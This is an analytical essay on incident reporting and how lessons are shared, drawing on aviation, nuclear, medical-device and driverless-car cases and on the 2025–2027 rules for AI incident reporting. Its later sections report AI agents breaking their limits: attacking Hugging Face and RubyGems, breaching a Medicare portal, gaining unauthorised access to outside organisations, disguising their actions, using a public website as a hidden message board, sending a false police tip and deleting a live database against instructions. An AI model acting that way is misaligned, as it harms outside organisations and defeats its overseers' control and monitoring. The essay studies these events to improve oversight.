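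Under-reporting is uneven, so multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor doesn't correct for it. Military flights made up 79 per cent of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to the collision. Not all of those flights were the Army's, but an analyst who ranked operators by the near misses in their own systems would have put the Army among the safest. Leveson and Turner cite a government study from the late 1980s which found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. When the Therac-25 accidents began, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such events, so a manufacturer that didn't believe a hospital's complaint could leave the regulator unaware of it.

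Public reports about AI agents have the same limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Of the cases where a generative AI system itself acted, 24 per cent involved actual harm, and the rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers and flaws reported before anyone exploited them. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40 per cent. The share therefore depends heavily on who publishes what, and is a poor measure of how often agents cause harm.

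Kumar and colleagues rule out using capture-recapture, a method researchers have applied to hazard logs, to estimate from the duplicates how many incidents never became public. They do so because their sources overlap and aren't random samples. When a news site picks up a story from a security blog, for example, the two reports aren't independent.

Such a registry is much better at showing what an analysis left out. This one contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. A developer who relied on those tests alone would miss the whole category. One good report is enough to expose a gap like this, as the omitted antibiotic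 doses in one hospital trust's records did for its FMEA.

No report exists for a failure that nobody noticed, like the first few times Borger's students tripped the fuses without knowing why. Automatic monitoring helps because it doesn't depend on anyone filling in a form, but somebody has to decide in advance what it should count. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the early estimates of close encounters conflicted and that there was no standard definition of one. A person can still report something that no one had thought to define, such as a striped burn.

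### Near misses that make people more confident

People may draw the wrong lesson even from a near miss that everybody notices. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to judge near misses as successes, and so feel safer afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

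The operator at Tyler had become insensitive to her machine's error messages because it stopped so often, with so little consequence. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In the tower at Washington, a manager described a habit of "making it work" when traffic was heavy.

A run of near misses without a collision doesn't show that the risk is low. None of the 85 closest encounters in the radar data ended in a collision, but by the 3/n formula, the chance of a collision in each such encounter could still have been as high as 3/85, or 3.5 per cent. At 26 encounters a year, that rate would produce nearly one collision a year. The airport's longer record without a collision would lower this upper limit, but only if traffic and routes had stayed much the same.

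These studies concern how people judge risk, but an organisation can set rules that don't depend on those judgments, such as reviewing every alert below a certain distance. Tinsley later wrote that organisations can learn from near misses but often don't, sometimes because of poor leadership and sometimes because of this psychology. The FAA's flagged encounters suggest that such rules are only a partial remedy, since an automatic system selected them and human reviewers then judged them harmless.

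### The complaint that reporting is reactive

Engineers who prefer to find hazards in advance sometimes complain that incident reporting is reactive, because someone has to be hurt or frightened before anyone learns anything. This is true for the patient in Marietta, since no report could have helped her unless an earlier failure, such as a blown fuse on a Therac-20, had led someone to the fault.

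It is less true of the other five. AECL didn't need to find the typing fault to protect patients. A proper investigation of the first overdose might not have found it, since finding it took luck and persistence even at Tyler. In September 1985, after the second overdose, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canadian regulators asked for one in November, but AECL didn't agree to fit it until 1987. Such a device probably wouldn't have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable was in the position the operator's final entry required, but it could have prevented the last one at Yakima.

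The complaint is strongest when a company repairs only the fault it has just found. Leveson and Turner consider this one of the main mistakes in the case because "There is always another software bug." By February 1987 an FDA official had concluded that the agency couldn't possibly find all the software's failure modes, so the FDA insisted on protection independent of the software. AECL's final plan included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever had caused it.

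The accidents also led AECL to redo its hazard analysis. The new study included software and found four potentially dangerous subsystems that the repairs agreed on so far didn't cover. One was the function that shut off the beam. The accident reports had therefore led AECL to find hazards that hadn't caused any reported accident.

An incident report helps the next patient only if the company acts on it quickly. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, but AECL still hadn't installed them nine months after Tyler.

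## Closed incident databases and learning between organisations

The last step in handling the packer's report is to check other systems for the same fault, and those systems often belong to other organisations. A rival company's robots may also slow down near people and block an aisle in a fire. The rival may not find out in time if it can't read the report.

### Degrees of closure

The packer's report could end up in any of these places:

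| Where the report is | Who can read it | What a rival robot maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own records | The manufacturer's staff | Nothing |
| A database shared by a club of operators | Members | Everything, if the club admits it |
| A regulator's confidential files | The regulator and the manufacturer | Nothing, unless the regulator sends out a warning |
| A public file with parts blacked out | Anyone | That robots were in the aisles during an alarm, but perhaps not why |
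| A public collection built from news stories | Anyone | Whatever a journalist found out |

An incident collection built from news stories is fully open, but it may contain little information. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the two main public collections of AI incidents relied on people submitting media reports. A false alarm in which nobody was hurt wouldn't make the news. Developers usually keep the detailed records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders then can't analyse them.

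An incident database can withhold who made a report, what happened, or both. People who defend closed databases mostly want to protect the reporter, but other organisations are harmed mostly by not knowing what happened.

### What it costs to learn alone

Suppose ten companies each run the same kind of machine for a million hours a year, and one failure mode occurs at random, on average once in five million hours. Together they run ten million hours a year, so the failure occurs about twice a year across all ten. If the companies share their reports, they first learn of the failure after six months on average, while a company that sees only its own records takes an average of five years.

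The failure happens only once if that first shared report leads all ten companies to repair their machines immediately, but ten times if each company learns only from its own failure. In that case, on average, about six of the ten will have had the failure within five years (10 × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 6.3), and the last will have it after nearly 15 years (5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 14.6).

This assumes that the machines and their surroundings are alike, that the failure rate stays constant, that somebody recognises the first failure and finds its cause, and that the repair is instant and works everywhere. It also assumes that each of the ten companies keeps its machines running until it has had the failure. If every repair takes a year instead, two more failures occur in either case, which makes three with sharing and twelve without, so sharing reduces failures by a factor of four rather than ten.

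Sharing reports saves even more time when engineers need several events to see a pattern. If they need three similar reports before they suspect a common cause, the ten companies together have them after 18 months on average, while a company on its own needs 15 years, longer than many products stay in use. The hospitals that owned a Therac-25 were in the same position as the lone company, since none had more than two of the overdoses.

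### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that height was safe. The chart's side view had misled them because it didn't properly show the height restrictions, and they had also misunderstood what the controller's wording allowed.

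Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. They reported the incident through United's new internal programme, which accepted anonymous reports. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. But as NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) explains, nobody had an accepted way to spread such a warning quickly to the rest of the industry, so the lesson stayed within United.

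The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, agreed in August to run the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in an account with their name and telephone number so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the strip of paper that carried the name. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if they are reported promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Anyone can search the published accounts.

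According to NASA ASRS, the programme had processed more than 338,000 reports by 1996 without breaking a reporter's confidentiality, and had sent out more than 2,500 alerts. The alerts in one issue included faulty gyroscopes in a Boeing 747's autopilot and ambiguous taxiway signs in Louisiana. A rival airline could act on either alert without knowing who had reported the problem.

ASRS has two main weaknesses. Investigators can't ask the reporter new questions once NASA has returned the identification strip. And because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often something happens. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself states this limit.

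In 2007 the FAA launched a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which can calculate rates. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and the reports that pilots file with their employers, and analysts combine these with the FAA's own data. An airline can find out, for example, whether its crews get more ground-proximity warnings per 10,000 flights than the industry as a whole. The airlines supply their data on the understanding that it stays within the programme, so the public sees only selected findings. This confidentiality probably gives analysts data they couldn't get otherwise. But the data still has a gap wherever an operator uses the same airspace and doesn't contribute, as was the case with the Army over the Potomac.

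### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a false signal closed a water valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost its water supply. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that this valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Within six minutes, the water left in the reactor was hot enough to boil at the reduced pressure. Steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank whose gauge the operators used to judge how much water they had, so the gauge rose to its maximum while the reactor was losing water. After about 25 minutes, an operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed another valve behind it.

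The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and the event did little harm. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. The operators saw the gauge rise, thought there was too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

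Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had the information to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at its plants, and it hadn't told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent the manufacturer a similar warning. It took nine months to reply and never told the other plants.

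Operators can miss the lesson of an incident even when it isn't secret, as happened with Davis-Besse. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, a blog critical of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says the event appeared in a routine monthly list that the NRC sent to every plant. The operators at Three Mile Island evidently still didn't expect that the gauge could read full while the reactor was leaking. The plant's screening of other plants' reports was also unlikely to help. The analysts had no nuclear background, their summaries could take months to reach the right person, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

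Even a better-run plant would have struggled to find the one important report among thousands of unimportant ones. The NRC wrote in 1982 that US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and that screening them all was expensive and demanding for any one utility. In the ten-company example, sharing works because the first report goes straight to people who understand it, and nobody has to search for it.

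### The nuclear industry's own exchange

In response, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO's staff screen events from all the plants, work out which could happen elsewhere, send reports to members, and inspect their plants. After the Chernobyl disaster, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended much the same idea to other countries. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes reports whose recommendations members are expected to carry out, and visiting teams that check how well each station has done so. ASRS has no equivalent of those visits, which may matter more than publication for a lesson like the one from Davis-Besse.

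The public can't read INPO's reports. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) examined the effect of this. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year, but over two years it had dropped about 12 (roughly 6 per cent of those it would otherwise have issued) because INPO had already alerted the industry. One dropped notice concerned a type of relief valve that had caused trouble at three plants over five years. A wrongly set part could make the valve leak or discharge too much, and so disable the safety system it was attached to.

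The plants had to report such events to the NRC anyway, and those reports stayed public. GAO pointed out that the public lost the NRC's judgement that a problem at one plant might affect others. An outside engineer most needs that judgement, because the important events are hard to pick out from the full list. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had written to its members.

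Lessons from other new plants would be most useful to companies starting their first reactor, but these companies may not have access to them. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that such companies may not yet be members, and so can't see the results of WANO's reviews of other new plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a database of inspections that is available on request to anyone in the industry, but a newcomer may not know it exists.

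It's hard to say how much safer INPO made its members. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied reductions in the risk of unplanned outages at American reactors after Three Mile Island. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts great stress on the equipment. But the NRC, the regulator, imposed many changes in the same years, so a fall in outages doesn't show how much INPO contributed.

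### Files that only the regulator could read in full

For about two decades, the FDA let some makers of medical devices report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of one at a time, and the summaries didn't appear in its public database. In March 2019, Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. In 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. The hidden one had nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions, so a surgeon who searched the public records would have found less than 1 per cent of the total.

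The agency ended the programme and in June 2019 published the old files, which held about 5.7 million reports.

The agency had a reasonable argument for summaries. Reviewers have limited time, and they learn little about the cause of a known malfunction from the thousandth report of it. Some of the hidden reports probably wouldn't have added a new failure mode to anyone's list. But a hospital also uses reports to judge how often a known failure happens. If its FMEA team looked up staplers and found 84 reports from the whole country, it could rate a common malfunction as rare and decide not to keep a spare in the operating theatre. The summaries also didn't have to be secret. In 2018 the agency set up another summary scheme, for malfunctions only, and put its reports in the public database.

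Crash reports for automated driving can be published with important details redacted. In 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver assistance. The order let them claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and for the written account of the crash. In the following years Tesla claimed confidentiality for nearly all its written accounts, while Waymo's were mostly public.

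Outsiders can still count the redacted crashes and sort them by date, place and severity. But without the written account, nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether ten crashes had one cause or ten. Outsiders therefore can't use the Good-Turing estimate, which needs the number of kinds of failure seen only once. Without the software version, they also can't tell whether a failure appeared after an update, as the school bus failure did. They know the cause of that failure only because Waymo had to describe it in a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. Tick-box fields are a poor substitute for a written account. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the balance between fixed categories and free text among the unsettled questions for AI.

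According to Jackson in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, NHTSA published what car companies told it about warranty claims, defects and complaints until a rule change in 2004. Jackson still thought carmakers were far ahead of the software industry, which had no comparable collection of data. Many software companies wouldn't say how many defects a patch repaired or how serious those defects were.

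### The case for keeping reports closed

INPO argued that its reports were useful because plant staff spoke frankly, and that they would stop if outsiders could read what they said. A campaign group that wanted the reports took the NRC to court. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with secrecy, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises. Agencies could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish. The Department of Justice noted that the court kept an older test, which asked what harm disclosure would do, alongside the new rule. So a regulator who asked politely for information was less free to publish it than one who demanded it. (The Supreme Court dropped much of the older test in 2019, which made it easier to withhold compulsory reports as well.)

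There is some evidence that protecting people who report incidents brings in more reports. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a guide that an aviation industry group published in 2004, describes a 2001 Danish law that made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept their reports confidential, and protected controllers from punishment if they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. Denmark changed several things at once, so protection may not explain the whole rise, and some of it may have come from controllers reporting minor events they would once have ignored.

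The ten-company example can take candour into account. Let p be the share of failures that somebody reports and understands, and k the number of groups that learn separately. A group goes through 1/p failures on average before it gets a usable report, whatever its size, so the expected total is:

k / p

With invented values for p, that gives:

| Arrangement | k | p | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
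| Ten companies with private records | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Public database, no protection for reporters | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Club of eight, two companies outside | 3 | 0.8 | 3.75 |
| Club of all ten | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Public lessons, protected reporters | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Private records do worse than an open database unless they make people more than ten times as willing to report. A club can do better than an open database even if it leaves some companies out, which counts in favour of INPO and ASIAS. But the last two rows of the table give the same result. If reporters are just as frank when NASA publishes their accounts without their names, the club gains nothing by keeping the lesson private, and any company outside the club has to learn it separately.

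Another argument is that closed databases hold better reports as well as more of them. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) describes a study of 377 reports from open databases in aviation, cars, rail, energy and other industries. The root cause analyses were poor, some too shallow and others unavailable to the researchers. The reports rarely contained enough detail about software faults or mistaken specifications for anyone to learn how to avoid them. Aerospace, rail, power plants and the process industry did better than the car industry, which the researchers attributed to regulation. They also found that open reports tended to be less informative than closed ones, even in industries where the law requires a root cause analysis.

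They then interviewed eight safety experts to check these findings. One thought far more incidents involved software than the records showed. The experts' accounts also suggested that analysts often stop at too general a level because they can't separate the technologies involved or don't know enough about the system's design.

The finding about open and closed reports deserves some caution because all 377 reports came from open databases, so the study didn't compare two samples of the same kind. The difference also has at least two possible explanations. People may report more to a closed database, or they may report the same details to both and somebody may remove them before publication. The first would be a reason to keep databases closed, and the second a reason to publish more. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the closed and open versions of the same reports, which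 Gleirscher and colleagues didn't do.

Some open reports are also very informative, such as the Australian one on Qantas flight 72. Its investigators had legal powers to obtain information and plenty of time to use it, which probably mattered more than whether the report was public. A badly investigated incident will mislead readers whether the database is open or closed. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. One investigation blamed floor mats and sticky pedals. NASA ran tests and analysed the code but reached no firm conclusion, and a later review of the code found defects that it presented as likely causes.

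Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, looked at this problem in the early 1990s while trying to count deaths in computer-related accidents. The records were so poor that MacKenzie's estimate for the whole world up to 1992 was 1,100, give or take 1,000. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, MacKenzie noted that confidential databases might reduce under-reporting if they were independent and well known. ASRS is confidential, independent and well known, and still publishes its accounts of incidents, whereas a company's private records are only confidential.

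### Whether companies learn from other companies' accidents

The ten-company example also assumes that companies act on what they read. Researchers have tested this assumption by checking whether a company's accident rate falls after other companies have accidents.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines generally improved more when their earlier accidents had varied causes. The paper's explanation is that a mixture of causes makes people search more deeply, whereas people facing a run of similar causes tend to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot. An earlier version of *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Ni, 2000) separated specialist airlines from generalists. Only the specialists learned from the variety in their own accidents, while the generalists learned from the experience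 of others and from improvements in technology. If that's right, pooling reports won't help every member equally.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used later data, from 1990 to 2007, and found that airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after ones that gave no clear warning. The danger was obvious in United's escape near Dulles, but apparently not in most of the close encounters over the Potomac, given how the FAA's reviewers treated them. Publishing every one of those encounters might therefore have changed little.

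Baum and Dahlin (2007) found that American freight railways between 1975 and 2001 learned mostly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to what they were aiming for. Railways with rates well above or below that level learned more from the experience of other railways.

Companies do appear to learn from each other, though less reliably than the example assumes. None of these studies directly tests the effect of secrecy, because aviation and rail accidents were already public. It's also hard to separate learning from compliance with regulators. After a serious crash, a regulator may order every airline to change its equipment or training, and accident rates could fall even at airlines where nobody had read the report.

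### Protecting the reporter and publishing the lesson

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) comes closest to keeping the reporter's identity secret without also keeping the account secret. NASA, which can't punish anyone, holds the reporter's name only for as long as an analyst needs it and makes the account public. The system also depends on the FAA's promise to waive penalties, since a pilot may be recognisable from the flight even when NASA removes the name.

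The NRC could achieve something similar without opening INPO's files. It could publish its own notice based on the event report that the plant had to file anyway. This would tell outsiders which events matter, and plant staff could still speak frankly to INPO. The auditors recommended essentially this in 1991.

The need for candour is a weaker reason to keep the driverless car reports secret, because companies have to file them and no individual is confessing to anything. If the reports were published, companies might write vaguer accounts, so NHTSA would need to specify what each account must contain and reject those that fall short. Some details, such as a passenger's name or address, should stay out of the published version. Protecting trade secrets might justify withholding a line about how the software works, but it's hard to see how it could justify withholding the fact that a car drove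 between two cones.

ASIAS and WANO keep both the reporter's identity and the lesson confidential. They could publish a short description of each new failure mode without releasing the recordings or staff comments behind it. If they released everything, they might receive less data. WANO's inspections can also check whether operators know how to respond to a failure, which publication can't do. The Davis-Besse incident was on a list that every plant received, but a visiting team could have asked the operators at Three Mile Island what they would do if the gauge read full with the relief valve open.

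Removing names hides identities less well when an industry has few companies. ASRS receives reports from many thousands of pilots, so an account of a confusing taxiway sign could have come from almost any of them. If only two companies make a certain kind of warehouse robot, readers will guess which company's robots blocked the exits, even if the report doesn't name it. The database can still remove the names of the packer and the supervisor. But it can't realistically keep the manufacturer anonymous unless it also removes the description of the robots, and then the other company can't check its own robots for the same problem.

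## What the rules on AI incidents require and who sees the reports

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so rules on reporting incidents with these models face the same difficulty as with the two robot makers. The rules are also new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. California followed in January 2026, the White House began work on a federal process in October 2026, and New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

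| Scheme | What developers report | Deadline | Who reads it | What other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority, then the European Commission | No routine sharing |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No routine sharing |
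| California | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly report of anonymised totals, from January 2027 |
| New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports exempt from the public records law |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | The White House wants immediate disclosure | Three federal agencies | Officials are still designing the process |

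### Two duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. In the definition that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
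- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened, and then to investigate. The authority informs the Commission. The article does not require anyone to tell the makers of similar systems.

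Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* explains that this reporting duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed much of what it requires for high-risk systems. For example, the duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

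Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

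### The state laws

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
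2. A catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of several listed ways.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

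The developer has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it arose from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These reports are exempt from public records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention sharing them with other developers.

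Other developers will have to rely on the yearly report, which will contain anonymised, aggregated information and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A developer who reads a total of "two incidents of the fourth kind" would not learn how a model got past its monitor.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in New York, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The state's oversight office, DIGIT, announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal in November. That same month, its attorney general added a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has the same deadline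 as New York and much the same definition of an incident.

All three laws depend on the developer knowing what its model is doing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that this fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. They want reporting duties to extend to the other companies that deploy a model. They also think an agent's danger comes from its independence, its tools and where people use it, which a threshold based on computing power does not measure.

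### The federal process

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent breaking out of its test environment. In October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a day later.

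The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into the actions. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

This definition suits a hazard analysis much better than the state definitions do, because it depends on what the agent did rather than how much damage followed. The guidance, which companies can ignore, also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system runs again.

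### Who heard about the Hugging Face attack

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

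Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach a similar view by going through the definition. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident. They take its conditions in turn:

- *Deception of the developer.* The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means of solving the task.
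- *Outside a test designed to bring this out.* This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- *A materially higher catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest to show, since the attack was a long way from killing 50 people.

They were writing in July, before Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that some agents had disguised their actions. That finding makes the first condition easier to meet but doesn't help with the last. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident meets the conditions, even though a report is meant to start one.

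OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably leaves the attack out, because it caused none of the listed harms, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

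Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that, after being notified, the AI Office judged the documents from both companies insufficient and asked for more. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

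OpenAI didn't file reports on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

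Neither incident caused much known harm, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that neither was "serious". But an agent that finds an outside place to leave messages has shown that the assumption of isolation is wrong, as it was in July. Nobody was hurt in the United crew's escape near Dulles or by the stuck valve at Davis-Besse either, and a rule that covered only incidents with injuries would have excluded both.

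### The Medicare portal and the delay before discovery

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September, a month after discovering the breach, in an email to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. According to Information Age, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

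The American state laws probably wouldn't have helped, since nobody was hurt. Reports under those laws also go to a state office. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell a system's owner that an agent has entered it, although the owner must check what the agent took or changed.

The dates suggest that the breach went unnoticed for about two months, and that Australia learned of it a month after that. If the report had been due within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have learned of the breach roughly four weeks sooner. The same limit would have made almost no difference in another case, in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before the company knew. Legal deadlines like California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company with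 poor monitoring can meet them even if its reports arrive months after the incident.

OpenAI's reason for waiting is common, and the rules can address it. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first, and SB 53 lets a developer amend a report later.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI set out a way to close these gaps in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies' own announcements, from their victims, from independent researchers and from government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. It makes seven recommendations, each of which bears on something that went wrong in 2026 or in an older industry:

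| Recommendation | Where it would matter |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Agents use an outside website as a message board |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI's outside investigators had a limited, voluntary brief |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Five days passed before the public knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face |
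| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators need a record that agents haven't altered |
| Try out "safe harbours" that encourage early, frank reports | Pilots report more freely when the regulator waives penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them, and share the lessons | Babcock & Wilcox didn't tell its customers about its stuck valves |

The last recommendation would improve other companies' hazard analyses the most, but it depends on the first two, because developers can't learn from an incident at another company if that company was never required to record it.

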